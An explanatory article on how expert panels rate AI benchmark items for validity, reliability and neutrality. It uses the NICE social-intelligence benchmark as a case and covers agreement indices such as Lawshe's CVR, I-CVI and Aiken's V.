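# Expert rating of benchmark items for validity, reliability and neutrality: procedures, thresholds and agreement statistics

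## What a rating panel judges, and how one benchmark was rated

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare what AI systems can do. The result is usually the share of questions a system gets right, which is useful only if the questions are good. Some benchmark makers therefore borrow a step from psychological and educational testing. Before using the questions, they ask a panel of experts to score each one for quality, and they rewrite or drop those with low scores. They publish the panel's average scores with the benchmark, and often a statistic for how closely the experts agreed.

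An item is one test question with its answer options and answer key. The answer key is the response (or the order of responses) that the test's makers count as correct. A rater is a panel member who scores items. The construct is the ability or trait that the makers want the test to measure.

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. An item of that type might ask how much change a shopper gets from two euros after buying three pens at 40 cents each, with 80 cents as the answer key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for large language models, describes the construct GSM8K is meant to measure as multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe reasoning directly, so the makers infer it from answers to such problems. That inference can fail even when the answer key is correct, because a model trained on a nearly identical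 problem may produce "80 cents" from memory.

Experts can disagree about both the answer key and the construct when a benchmark tests social skill, empathy or moral judgement, whereas nobody disputes the key to an arithmetic test. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles contained evidence that the scores reflected the construct. Panel ratings can provide such evidence fairly cheaply because they require no test takers.

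### Validity, reliability and bias as testers use the words

The testing profession's main rulebook is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education have published it together since 1966, and the latest English edition dates from 2014. The *Standards* defines validity as the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses.

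This attaches validity to an interpretation of scores for a purpose. AERA, APA and NCME call the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. In one of their examples, evidence that a mathematics test's scores help to place pupils in the right next course does not justify using the same scores to evaluate teachers.

Writers on AI benchmarks usually speak of construct validity, meaning how far the evidence supports reading scores as measures of the construct. A test can fall short in two directions. It can leave out part of the construct, as a test of anxiety does if it covers only bodily reactions and ignores emotions and thoughts. Or something foreign to the construct can push scores up or down. A mathematics test full of long, difficult sentences is partly a reading test, and pupils who are still learning the language will lose marks on it for the wrong reason. (Both examples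 follow AERA, APA and NCME.)

Content validity is what a panel can judge most directly. It concerns how relevant the items are to the construct and how well they cover it as a set. AERA, APA and NCME regard validity as a single thing with several sources of evidence, so they use the phrase "evidence based on test content" instead. They accept expert judgement as one way of getting this evidence. The other sources they list are the processes by which test takers reach their answers, the statistical relations among items, the relation of scores to other measures, and the consequences of testing, all of which require somebody to take the test. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond, in a review of methods for judging test content, consider content evidence necessary for any test of knowledge or skill.

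Raters who score items one at a time can judge each item's relevance but not the test's coverage. For example, they can rate an item about facial expressions as relevant to social perception, but such ratings won't reveal that the test has no items about tone of voice.

*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2025), a handbook chapter, describes score reliability as how consistent scores stay over replications of a measurement. A replication might be sitting the test again a few days later, taking an equivalent form with different items, or having a second qualified person mark the same answers. The more a test taker's score varies between replications while their ability stays the same, the lower the reliability.

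Only random error reduces reliability in this sense. AERA, APA and NCME give the example of a wrong answer key, which matters a good deal for benchmarks. If the key to the shopping item were wrongly set to 70 cents, every competent test taker would lose the mark each time they took the test. Because the error is systematic, it makes the scores less valid but not less reliable.

Bias also has a technical meaning. In NCME's *Assessment Glossary*, the bias that matters for fairness arises when a test leaves out parts of the construct, or when factors outside the construct influence scores, and this affects some groups of test takers differently from others. Analysts check response data for differential item functioning, which occurs when test takers of equal ability but from different groups have unequal chances of answering an item correctly. Fairness is broader than the absence of measurement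 bias. *Realizing fairness through accessibility for all test takers and for specific groups* (2025) also includes equitable treatment during testing and access to the construct. The test maker ETS bases the definition of fairness in its fairness review guidance on validity, so a biased item is one of those that damage the meaning of scores.

Testing organisations also have people read items for bias. WestEd's *Framework for Collecting Evidence for Test Validation* (2020) describes reviewers who know the groups in question, and often belong to them, checking that no item gives a group an unfair advantage or disadvantage.

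Unlike an analyst of response data, a rater on a benchmark panel has no scores to look at. The rater reads an item, usually before any system has attempted it, and in effect predicts whether it will draw on the intended ability, whether careful readers will all take it the same way, and whether it will trip up one group more than another. Experts may be good at such predictions, and reading the item is the quickest way to find some faults, such as a misprint or a plainly wrong key. Still, an average validity rating of 4.4 summarises opinions about items and does not show how well test scores correlate with another measure of the same ability. AERA, APA and NCME write that a careful review by a diverse panel may point to sources of irrelevant difficulty, which then require further investigation.

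### NICE and its ranking items

Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put their benchmark, *NICE*, through a fuller version of this procedure than most makers attempt. The team, from Zhejiang University and Huawei, published it in May as a test of social intelligence in large language models, meaning the capacity to understand, integrate into and adapt to social environments. The items are in Chinese and draw mainly on Chinese settings. The name stands for norm, interaction, cognition and experience, four categories that the team divides into 11 dimensions, such as communication or social responsibility, and then into 34 narrower facets. Each of the 137 items targets one facet, so a wrong answer points to a particular weakness, and every dimension has at least 12 items.

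Two researchers with backgrounds in psychology wrote the items. One composed the scenes and questions, the other the candidate responses. About two thirds of the items are adaptations of existing material and the rest are new. (The totals in the paper are 88 and 49, though the rows of the same table add up to 91 and 46.)

A NICE item describes a social situation, asks a question about it and gives three responses for the test taker to rank from best to worst. The writers aimed for one response that suits the situation and its norms, one that is partly reasonable, and one that misses the point or oversteps a boundary. A model earns the mark only if its full ranking matches the answer key, so it gets no credit for placing the best response correctly but swapping the other two. A random ranking would match the key one time in six.

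Each item has three to six candidate responses, which the makers sort into optimal, suboptimal and worst pools. For the test, they draw one response from each pool with a fixed random seed. An item with two responses in each pool could yield eight different sets of three, and it is sound in general only if the answer key holds for all eight.

One item, from the nonverbal communication facet, concerns a first meeting between people. All the models and human participants picked the same response as the best. The answer key ranks "bowing at 180 degrees" last, as did 10 of the 14 people in the human comparison group, but two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, ranked it second in all three runs. In follow-up explanations, GPT-5.5 interpreted the bow as politeness, whereas a human participant saw it as an implausible breach of real-world convention. Qi and colleagues conclude that language models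 may overvalue explicit deference and fail to penalise behaviour that does not fit the context.

That may well be right, but the item also shows how much a rater has to decide before choosing each number from 1 to 5 on the form. Few people can bow 180 degrees, so the rater must decide whether the item measures a sense of how deeply to bow to a stranger or whether the test taker notices an absurd number. The rater must also decide whether the absurd bow is so clearly worse than the middle response that reversing their order deserves no credit, and whether the key assumes a view of proper deference that people from another region or generation would reject.

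### Rating the framework, then rating the items

Qi and colleagues collected two sets of expert ratings, one of the framework (the scheme of categories and dimensions they drew up first) and one of the items. A reader who skims the paper could easily mistake the framework's results for the items' results.

The team began the framework with a literature review and interviews with 10 experts. Sixteen experts then scored each component of the draft on a 4-point scale for necessity, relevance and discriminability (how well it could be told apart from neighbouring components). The average coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, was 19.11%, below the limit of 30%. The team also reports an "item-level content validity index" of 0.92. This index is the share of raters who give a single item, here a component of the framework, one of the favourable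 scores. Five experts afterwards discussed the disputed dimensions and voted anonymously on eight issues. Nine experts compared the importance of the components in pairs to produce weights.

This work concerns coverage, which cannot be judged by rating single items. If the 11 dimensions represent social intelligence fairly, a dozen items on each is a reasonable start. But the 19.11% and the 0.92 would be the same even if all 137 items were bad.

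A total of 12 raters, none of whom had helped write the items, later rated them on a 5-point scale using three criteria. These criteria resemble the professional terms more in name than in meaning.

| Criterion in NICE | What the raters judged | Evidence from outside a panel that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether the item measures the dimension and facet that its writers intended | How scores relate to other measures of the same ability |
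| Reliability | Whether the wording is clear, the gradient of responses stable, and the answer key accurate and interpretable | Repeated testing, for consistency; an independent check of the key, for accuracy |
| Neutrality | Whether the item is free of bias and of unneeded value assumptions | Responses from groups of equal ability |

The reliability criterion in the middle row only partly matches the profession's use of the term. Clear wording does help make scores consistent, but the accuracy of the key has no connection with reliability in that sense because, as AERA, APA and NCME explain, a wrong key is a systematic error and harms validity. The NICE raters' scores are better described as rated reliability, an opinion that the item is clearly worded and its key stable. The criteria also overlap a little. In the appendix, Qi and colleagues list "unnecessary ambiguity" among the faults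 that neutrality should exclude, so a rater could have taken points off for a vague phrase under either heading.

The study includes a small amount of data on score reliability. Qi and colleagues ran each of five models three times over the whole benchmark. The 12 communication items gave 60 combinations of model and item, and in 78.3% of them the model was either right all three times or wrong all three times. This high figure is unsurprising because the models ran at the setting that makes their output as repeatable as possible, and three runs over identical text can't show how scores would change with a different sample of items. Still, the runs measure the consistency of scores, which the panel's reliability ratings do not.

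Qi and colleagues decided in advance that an item needed at least 3.5 on each criterion to stay in the benchmark. An item with 3 for neutrality would fall short even with a perfect 5 for validity. The makers revised any item that fell short and had it rated again, over three rounds.

In the first round, two internal raters scored each item in the initial pool on the three criteria and picked its best and worst responses. The makers could then see whether other people would arrive at the intended order. Picking responses is close to taking the test, and it can expose a faulty key in a way that a score of 4 for "reliability" cannot. When the raters disagreed or the order seemed unstable, they discussed the item with its writers until they reached a consensus or the writers had substantially changed it.

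In the second round, 10 external raters independently scored the revised pool on the same scales and added written comments. They looked for remaining ambiguity, items that no longer matched their construct, cultural bias, and candidate responses too similar to rank. The makers then revised some items, and in the third round the raters who had scored those items low checked the revisions and scored them again.

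Across the first two rounds, 12 raters scoring 137 items on three criteria would give 4,932 scores, not counting any re-scoring. The published average for each dimension is between 3.8 and 4.7.

AERA, APA and NCME set out what test makers should disclose when they rely on expert opinion: how they chose the experts, what qualifications and instructions the experts had, whether the experts reached their decisions independently, and how far they agreed. Qi and colleagues cover much of this. They state eligibility rules for the raters, and they kept all 12 unaware of the models' later results. The second precaution is useful because a rater who knew that every leading model had failed an item might be inclined to call it flawed or admire its difficulty. The raters were not independent throughout. According to the paper, they worked independently in the external round, but the first round included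 discussion, and the agreement figures are for final scores, after the revisions.

### How other social benchmarks checked their items

Qi and colleagues compare NICE with eight other benchmarks of social ability. Social IQa and ToMBench test everyday social reasoning and the understanding of other minds. EmoBench deals with emotion, CMoralEval with morality, HEART with emotional support, and RoleBench with role-playing. SocialBench and SOTOPIA place models in social interactions. The counts below come from Qi and colleagues.

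| Benchmark | Source of the items | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | Crowdsourcing | 8 people per item, 2 rounds, plus a control for artefacts |
| ToMBench | Human writers | 3 people per item, 2–3 rounds |
| EmoBench | Human writers, with ideas from a language model | 4 people per item |
| CMoralEval | Existing texts, with help from a language model | 2 people and 1 expert per item |
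| RoleBench | Scripts and a language model | Review of a sample; number unclear |
| SocialBench | Several sources, with help from a language model | 3 people per item |
| SOTOPIA | A language model, drawing on existing datasets | The makers (number unclear) and a language model |
| HEART | Variants of existing support conversations | 5 people per item |
| NICE | Human writers | 12 people per item, 3 rounds |

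Benchmarks usually use three to five people per item. Social IQa uses eight, and the number is unclear for two benchmarks. NICE uses far more people per item than the others, which is easier because it is small. A team can ask a dozen specialists to read 137 items, but hardly tens of thousands.

Of the 12 raters, two rated the first draft and 10 rated the revised one, so all 12 judged the same text only when an item was not altered between the rounds. An item that changed after the external round may have had its final wording confirmed by a single rater. The number of raters is also an incomplete measure, because answering an item, approving it and scoring it on three scales are different tasks. Four people who each answered every item without seeing the key might check a benchmark's keys better than 10 people who scored them for accuracy.

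A larger panel averages out individual mistakes. If one rater in 10 misreads a scene, the other nine will mostly offset the error. Adding raters does much less to correct shared error, where all raters misjudge an item in the same direction. If every NICE rater had found the 180-degree bow amusing and clearly worst, the item would have received high scores and close agreement whether or not the key was fair.

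The makers of a benchmark have several decisions to make about a rating exercise like this one, and others could decide differently. The first is how to word the questions on validity and reliability, which determines what the raters are judging. The makers also decide how high to set the threshold and whether to apply it to the panel's average or to each rater's score. The NICE team used the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation to show agreement, while other indices would compare the ratings with chance or with the greatest possible disagreement. The rules for revision determine who scores an item again and how much pressure there is to raise the score. Neutrality is a separate case because response data from different groups can contradict the raters. The choice of panel members largely determines which mistakes they are likely to share. Errors that the panel missed can show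 up once people and models answer the items.

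## The questions put to raters about validity and reliability

To score an item's validity, the raters in the study by Qi and colleagues had to know which dimension and facet its writers intended. This is a fit rating, in which the writers name the construct and raters score how well the item matches it. In a sorting task, raters instead see several constructs with their definitions and choose the one the item measures. Raters can give an item very high fit scores and still disagree about which construct it measures when they sort it.

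### What a fit rating leaves open

In an invented item in the style of NICE, a colleague says "I'm fine" in a flat voice and looks away, and the test taker ranks three replies. The writers meant the item to measure social perception, which in NICE includes identifying social cues accurately. A rater who knows this will look for cues, find the flat voice and averted eyes, and give a 5. If the writers had instead named social understanding, which in NICE means inferring people's unexpressed thoughts and needs, the same rater would have looked for an unexpressed feeling and probably given a 5 again.

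Qi and colleagues had raters score the components of their framework for discriminability, but not the items. NICE is supposed to show which ability a model lacks, so an item that fits two dimensions equally well is a problem. Such an item may not matter much in a benchmark that reports only a total score.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, used a similar form for a questionnaire on how satisfied people are with explanations of an AI system. They asked 35 people at a research meeting to mark each of nine statements as essential for measuring "explanation satisfaction", useful but not essential, or not necessary. The ninth statement, that the explanation lets the user judge when to trust the tool, could equally belong to a measure of trust. Hoffman and colleagues treat trust as a separate thing to measure, but raters had no way to indicate this overlap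 on the form.

### Sorting tasks and their indices

Laosinchai (2024), in *Adapting the Index of Item-Objective Congruence to Items with Multiple Objectives*, complains that far too many test developers have specialists rate each item against the intended objective alone. Rovinelli and Hambleton had offered a remedy in 1977, for tests of stated learning objectives. Their raters go through all the objectives and give +1 if the item measures an objective, −1 if it doesn't, and 0 if they are undecided. The results go into the index of item-objective congruence, which Laosinchai simplifies to

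$$I = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{intended}} - \bar{x}_{\text{others}}}{2}$$

The numerator is the item's average rating on its intended objective minus its average rating on all the others, and the denominator, 2, is the difference between the highest and lowest possible ratings. The index reaches 1 when every rater matches the item to its intended objective and to no other.

In Laosinchai's worked example, four raters judge one item against five objectives. All four give +1 to the intended objective, so the item would have scored perfectly if they had rated only its fit to that objective. But the other objectives average 0.5, −0.5, −0.75 and −1, which lowers the index to 0.72. The index rises to 0.75 if the item is counted as measuring both the intended objective and the one that averaged 0.5, so the ratings slightly favour treating it as a measure of both.

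Anderson and Gerbing (1991), in *Predicting the Performance of Measures in a Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, made raters choose a single construct. They proposed two indices:

$$p_{sa} = \frac{n_c}{N} \qquad\qquad c_{sv} = \frac{n_c - n_o}{N}$$

*N* is the number of raters, *n<sub>c</sub>* the number who assign the item to the intended construct, and *n<sub>o</sub>* the number who assign it to the wrong construct chosen most often. The proportion of substantive agreement, *p<sub>sa</sub>*, ranges from 0 to 1. The substantive-validity coefficient, *c<sub>sv</sub>*, ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative when more raters assign the item to any one wrong construct than to the intended one.

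Suppose 10 raters see the "I'm fine" item and do all three tasks.

| Task | The raters' answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score the item's fit to social perception from 1 to 5 | Six 5s and four 4s | Mean of 4.6 |
| Mark each of the 11 NICE dimensions +1, 0 or −1 | All give +1 to perception and to understanding, and −1 to the other nine | Congruence index of 0.9 |
| Assign the item to one dimension | Five choose perception and five choose understanding | *p<sub>sa</sub>* of 0.5, *c<sub>sv</sub>* of 0 |

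The mean is far above the 3.5 that NICE requires. The congruence index is also high, but only because it averages over nine dimensions that nobody would confuse with social perception. If the form had included only one such dimension, the same opinions would have produced an index of 0.5. Only the *c<sub>sv</sub>* of 0 reveals the problem, because it compares the intended construct with the strongest competing construct.

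### How published scales fare

Colquitt, Sabey and colleagues (2019), in *Content Validation Guidelines*, worked out what results are typical. They collected 112 new questionnaire scales published from 2010 to 2016 in four management and applied psychology journals, and compared each with two related constructs. The raters were employed Americans from an online work platform. Some did Anderson and Gerbing's sorting task, while others used Hinkin and Tracey's method, scoring how well each item fit its own construct and then each related construct. After data checks, 5,150 raters remained.

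To summarise the Hinkin and Tracey ratings, Colquitt and colleagues divide the average fit of items to their own construct by the number of points on the rating scale. They also calculate distinctiveness by averaging the differences between an item's fit to its own construct and its fit to each neighbouring construct, then dividing by the number of points minus one. If a scale averages 5.8 out of 7 on its own construct and 3.6 and 4.2 on two neighbours, the differences are 2.2 and 1.6, which average 1.9. Dividing by 6 gives a distinctiveness of 0.32.

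Nearly all the scales scored high on fit, with a median of 0.88 and a standard deviation across scales of only 0.06. The sorting results varied much more. The median *p<sub>sa</sub>* was 0.82, but scales ranged from 0.24 to 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.15. One scale averaged −0.52 on *c<sub>sv</sub>*, which means that raters mostly assigned its items to the wrong construct. Fit and distinctiveness correlated at only 0.40. In Hinkin and Tracey's demonstration, four leadership scales scored between 0.81 and 0.89 on fit but between 0.11 and 0.24 on distinctiveness, a milder version of the invented item's pattern.

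The norms come with labels from "lack of" to "very strong", and the label for a given score depends on how closely the scale correlates with neighbouring scales. A *c<sub>sv</sub>* of 0.67 is "strong" overall, "very strong" for a scale that correlates highly with neighbouring scales, and only "moderate" for one that correlates weakly. I would not rely on the exact cut-offs, because the band for the middle fifth of fit scores ends at 0.86, which excludes the median of 0.88.

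That adjustment addresses a weakness of sorting tasks, which is that their makers choose the alternatives. An item about reading faces will look very distinctive next to constructs such as punctuality and thrift. Colquitt and colleagues advise picking well-known constructs that are not causes, consequences, parts or broader versions of the intended one.

Benchmark makers can borrow Colquitt and colleagues' method more easily than their norms. Colquitt and colleagues warn against applying the norms to expert raters, who may recognise an item from the literature and not compare it with the definitions. They also exclude tests with an answer key, for which they suspect experts would make better raters. Both points apply to NICE, which uses expert raters and has an answer key.

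### Whether relevance ratings are evidence of validity

Beckstead argued in a 2009 article, *Content Validity Is Naught*, that ratings of relevance are not validity evidence at all. Messick and other theorists had already argued that validity is a property of score interpretations, not of a test's content, and a panel that has only read the items has no scores to interpret.

Raters can miss part of what an item measures. One deduction puzzle states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. Most raters would surely call this a test of basic deduction. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, analysed language models' results on 1,000 such puzzles to find items on which the results rose and fell together. The puzzles formed three clusters, which depended largely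 on the animal in the answer key. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the scores partly reflect a model's tendency to name particular animals, which raters could not have detected from any single puzzle.

Sireci and Faulkner-Bond, in *Validity evidence based on test content*, see the logic in Messick's argument but defend the term "content validity" because practitioners and lay readers understand it. They also cite Sireci's earlier account, which divides content validity into four elements: how the makers define the domain, how well the items represent the domain, how relevant the items are to it, and whether the makers developed the test properly. A fit rating bears on relevance, so it supplies only part of the evidence even under this sympathetic account.

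I think Anderson and Gerbing's data are a better reply to Beckstead. Two groups of 20 undergraduates sorted 35 statements, such as "I take dares just for fun", among five personality traits. The indices calculated from this sorting predicted how strongly each statement was tied to its trait in a later analysis of people's answers. Judgements about content can therefore help predict how items will perform, at least for short statements about personality.

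Colquitt and colleagues offer some further support. Reporting content validation of any kind made no difference to a scale's results, but scales validated with Hinkin and Tracey's method, which explicitly compares items with definitions, did somewhat better on fit and on both sorting indices. Only seven articles had used that method, though, and their authors may simply have been more careful.

Beckstead's "naught" seems too strong to me. Relevance ratings support the claim that the tasks belong to the construct, which is one step in the argument from a score to an ability. They can't support the whole argument, though some authors write as if they did. Hoffman and colleagues, for example, concluded that their scale "is valid" from the form described above and a trial in which eight volunteers rated good and bad explanations. But they had counted "useful but not essential" as a favourable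 answer on the form, and the difference between good and bad explanations in the trial was not statistically significant at the usual level.

### What raters can know about reliability

Careful raters can readily judge some of what NICE puts under "reliability", such as whether a pronoun could refer to either of two people or whether two of the responses say nearly the same thing. They are less able to predict how test takers will behave.

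Beck (2020), in *Ensuring content validity of psychological and educational tests*, sorts the questions that test developers put to experts by the type of answer they require. Some have an answer that is known or can be checked, such as whether the key to a mathematics item is correct. Others have a true answer that nobody has yet established, such as how often apprentices perform a certain task at work. The rest ask for an opinion, such as whether an item is relevant or clearly worded. In 72 reports on test development, Beck counted 113 questions to experts, of which 96 asked for an opinion, 12 had a known or checkable answer and 5 had an answer not yet established.

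Beck is particularly doubtful about asking experts whether test takers will find a wrong option plausible. The expert has to imagine what sort of person would choose it and then guess how common such people are. Beck calls this speculation and would drop the question.

Research on item difficulty gives some support for that view. In a 1998 study, *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty*, Impara and Plake asked 26 teachers to estimate how their own pupils would do on the items of a district science test. The teachers' estimates were more accurate for their pupils as a whole than for those on the borderline of passing, but neither set was very accurate. The teachers also knew the pupils, whereas a benchmark rater has to predict the answers of language models, some of which don't exist yet.

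Subject knowledge may not help raters much. In *Content Specificity of Expert Judgments in a Standard-Setting Study* (Plake and colleagues, 1994), specialists in English, mathematics, science and social studies rated items from a general education test. They used a version of the Angoff method, in which raters estimate how likely a barely qualified candidate is to answer each item correctly, and the estimates add up to a pass mark. Raters from outside a subject arrived at nearly the same pass marks as its specialists. This compares raters with other raters, so both groups could have been wrong about the candidates. Errors on single items can also cancel out when the estimates are added.

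Discrimination is harder still to judge by reading. An item discriminates well if test takers who do well on the rest of the test tend to get it right and weaker ones tend to get it wrong. Jiang and colleagues measured this for 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, an expert-reviewed benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, by correlating 72 models' scores on each item with their totals on the remaining items. MMLU-Pro had far fewer poor items than its predecessor, MMLU, so the more careful curation may well have helped. Some items that passed expert review still discriminated poorly, and Jiang and colleagues suggest checking them for ambiguity, a wrong answer key or irrelevant cues.

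### Three questions in one score

The NICE raters gave each item a single reliability score covering its wording, ranking and answer key. A score of 3 therefore doesn't show whether the rater found a phrase unclear, had trouble separating the middle and worst responses, or thought the key was wrong. These faults need different repairs, since a phrase is quick to fix but a wrong key may mean that the writer misunderstood the situation. Raters could explain their scores in written comments, which the makers presumably used when revising, but readers of the published averages don't have those comments.

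The composite also encourages people to average ratings that shouldn't be averaged. Suppose nine raters overlook a wrong answer key and give the item a 5, while the tenth notices and gives it a 1. The mean of 4.6 would be a reasonable summary of opinion if they were rating clarity of wording, but the one low score may be the only one that matters when they are checking the key. Beck argues that one competent expert can settle a question with a definite answer and that a majority vote on it makes no sense.

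The argument works well for arithmetic but less well for a benchmark like NICE. The best of three replies to an upset colleague is partly a matter of opinion, so a single expert can't settle it, and the quality of the key depends on how well experts agree. This makes it more important to find out what competent people would answer without seeing the key.

### Solving the item or approving the key

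A rater who sees the answer key before answering an item only has to find the key acceptable. The rater will often accept a plausible wrong key, because they can usually think of a reason for it. A rater who answers without seeing the key would reach the same wrong answer only by making the item writer's mistake independently or by luck.

Some invented percentages show how large the difference can be. If raters who solve an item blind reach the key 90% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, a match is nine times as likely with a right key as with a wrong one. If raters who see the key approve 95% of right keys but also 60% of wrong ones that look plausible, an approval is only about 1.6 times as likely with a right key. For three raters working independently, these factors multiply to 729 if all three match the key and about 4 if all three approve it. However,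 blind solving does not protect against errors that the raters share.

The two internal NICE raters did some of this in the first round, but Qi and colleagues don't report how often their picks matched the key.

The human comparison group comes closer to a blind test, because its 14 members ranked the responses without seeing the key. Their rankings matched the key 70% of the time overall and 52% of the time on communication, which also had the panel's lowest average reliability rating, 4.0. But self-consistency, which had the highest average rating, 4.5, had a match rate of only 58%, while emotional utilization had a rating of 4.1 and a match rate of 83%. Across the 11 dimensions, the published average reliability ratings and the match rates are almost uncorrelated, with a coefficient of about 0.06.

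This doesn't prove that the keys are wrong, because the 14 were ordinary educated adults, and a good test of social intelligence should contain items that some of them get wrong. A hard item and a faulty key can produce the same match rate among test takers. Answers given by the expert raters without seeing the key would have helped to separate the two. An item that ordinary people miss and experts get right is probably just hard, but if the experts also split, the makers have reason to doubt the key. The raters could have answered first, then scored the wording and the key on separate lines of the same form.

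## Thresholds for keeping an item

After ten raters have scored an item from 1 to 5, the benchmark's makers need a rule for deciding whether to keep it. They can require a minimum average score, as Qi and colleagues did with 3.5. They can also require that enough raters approve of the item, or that the median score is high enough and no rater strongly objects. The same scores often pass under one rule and fail under another. In the invented examples below, a score of 4 or 5 counts as approval.

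| Ten raters' scores | Mean of at least 3.5 | At least 8 approve | At least 9 approve | Median of at least 4, no score below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 4s, two 1s | Drop (3.4) | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Three 5s, seven 3s | Keep (3.6) | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| Six 4s, four 3s | Keep (3.6) | Drop | Drop | Keep |
| Nine 5s, one 1 | Keep (4.6) | Keep | Keep | Drop |

The bottom row matches the earlier example, in which only one rater notices a wrong answer key. Only the rule on the right would drop that item, but it would also drop a sound item that one rater had misread.

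### Counting the raters who approve

C. H. Lawshe, an industrial psychologist, published the content validity ratio (CVR) in 1975. American civil rights law had led courts and government agencies to examine employment tests, and Lawshe warned that they would decide what counted as evidence of content validity if psychologists couldn't agree on it. Lawshe's raters use the three-option form that Hoffman and colleagues later adopted, in which the top answer is "essential". The ratio compares the number of "essential" votes, *n<sub>e</sub>*, with half the number of raters, *N*:

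$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

Lawshe's content validity ratio is 1 if every rater calls the item essential, 0 if half of them do, and negative if fewer do. Because the ratio is just a rescaled percentage, Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, see Lawshe's real contribution in the accompanying table of cutoffs, which his colleague Lowell Schipper calculated. The cutoffs are set so that raters who voted by tossing a coin would rarely reach them. Ten such raters would produce eight or more "essential" votes 5.5% of the time and nine or more 1.1% of the time. Lawshe set the limit at 5%, so an item with ten raters needs nine "essential" votes.

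Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, reproduced almost all of Schipper's original values, using exact probabilities for panels of fewer than ten and a standard approximation for larger ones. Lawshe's article didn't explain how Schipper had calculated the values, and both men had died by the time Wilson and colleagues tried to find out. Wilson and colleagues suspected an error because the required ratio rises between eight raters and nine, although it generally falls as panels grow. The rise is genuine and occurs because votes come in whole numbers. Their 2012 replacement table had lower cutoffs, but they had misread a spreadsheet function in one calculation and left out a standard correction in another. Ayre and Scally advise against using that table and give exact values, some of which appear here.

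| Raters | "Essential" votes needed | CVR | Chance of at least that many from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 7 | 0.75 | 3.5% |
| 9 | 8 | 0.78 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.80 | 1.1% |
| 11 | 9 | 0.64 | 3.3% |
| 15 | 12 | 0.60 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 12 | 0.50 | 3.8% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.50 | 2.1% |
| 30 | 20 | 0.33 | 4.9% |
| 40 | 26 | 0.30 | 4.0% |

The argument for the cutoff is sound but limited. Raters choose among three options, which could suggest a chance rate of one third, but Lawshe treated the two lower options as one. The larger problem is that the cutoff guards against random rating, which nobody suspects experts of doing. If an item clears the cutoff, more than half of all experts like those on the panel would probably call it essential, which is a low standard for a test item.

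The item-level content validity index (I-CVI) is the share of raters who approve an item, usually by rating its relevance 3 or 4 on a four-point scale. Halek, Holle and Bartholomeyczik (2017), in *Development and evaluation of the content validity, practicability and feasibility*, a paper on a new assessment for dementia care, give the usual standard as at least 0.78 for panels of more than five raters. The threshold comes from a 1986 article by the nursing researcher Mary Lynn, whose probability argument took the standard error of a proportion into account. Test makers now apply it to panels of very different sizes, so the probability of reaching it by chance varies. If raters decided by coin toss, an item would get the required five approvals from six raters 11% of the time, but the required 11 approvals from 13 raters only 1% of the time. The 0.78 threshold is therefore better read as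 a conventional minimum level of approval.

Polit, Beck and Owen proposed a correction for chance in 2007, the modified kappa:

$$k^* = \frac{\text{I-CVI} - P_c}{1 - P_c} \qquad\qquad P_c = \binom{N}{A}\,0.5^N$$

*A* is the number of raters who approve, and *P<sub>c</sub>* is the probability that exactly that many would approve if each rater tossed a coin. *Psychometric properties of the Korean version* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a test of a translated health questionnaire, gives the values for ten raters. With eight approvals, *P<sub>c</sub>* is 0.044, and correcting for chance lowers the index from 0.80 to 0.79. The index falls from 0.70 to 0.66 with seven approvals and from 0.50 to 0.34 with five.

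The correction is small for items that most raters approve because *P<sub>c</sub>* is the probability of one exact count, and any exact count is fairly unlikely in a panel of ten. Researchers usually call a *k\** above 0.74 "excellent", a label from general guidelines for kappa statistics. With ten raters, an item again needs eight approvals to reach this level, so the modified kappa keeps the same items as the 0.78 rule. With five raters, four approvals are enough for an "excellent" *k\** of 0.76. However, five raters who decided by coin toss would produce four or more approvals 19% of the time, and an item needs all five approvals in Ayre and Scally's table.

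### Averages and medians

Qi and colleagues' cutoff of 3.5 is a convention that they don't derive from anything. It lies halfway between 3, the middle of the scale, and 4, the first clearly favourable score. They also write that they revised items with "any sub-threshold score", which could mean that a single 3 from one rater was enough to require revision. The published figures make this very unlikely. If every rater had given an item a 4 or a 5, its coefficient of variation could not have been above about 12%, but the average coefficients for the 11 dimensions range from 12% to 25%. Many items must therefore have kept some scores of 3 or lower, so Qi and colleagues must have applied the cutoff to average scores.

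Lewis Aiken, a psychologist, put the mean on a scale from 0 to 1 in a 1980 article:

$$V = \frac{\bar{x} - \text{lowest possible score}}{\text{highest possible score} - \text{lowest possible score}}$$

A mean of 3.5 on a five-point scale gives a *V* of 0.625. Aiken's critical values are based on a probability argument like Lawshe's, but assume that hypothetical raters are equally likely to pick each point on the scale. Ten such raters would reach a *V* of 0.70, or a mean of 3.8, slightly less than 5% of the time, and the NICE cutoff of 3.5 about 16% of the time. By Aiken's test, 3.5 is therefore too low for a panel of ten, although the test, like Lawshe's, makes the unrealistic assumption that raters choose at random.

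The median rule comes from medicine, where RAND, a research organisation, developed it with the University of California, Los Angeles, to decide when a procedure is appropriate. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* (Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues, 2016) describes how nine experts, five from universities and four from clinical practice, read a review of the evidence and rate the procedure from 1 to 9 for a given type of patient. The procedure counts as appropriate if the median rating is between 7 and 9 and the panel is "without disagreement".

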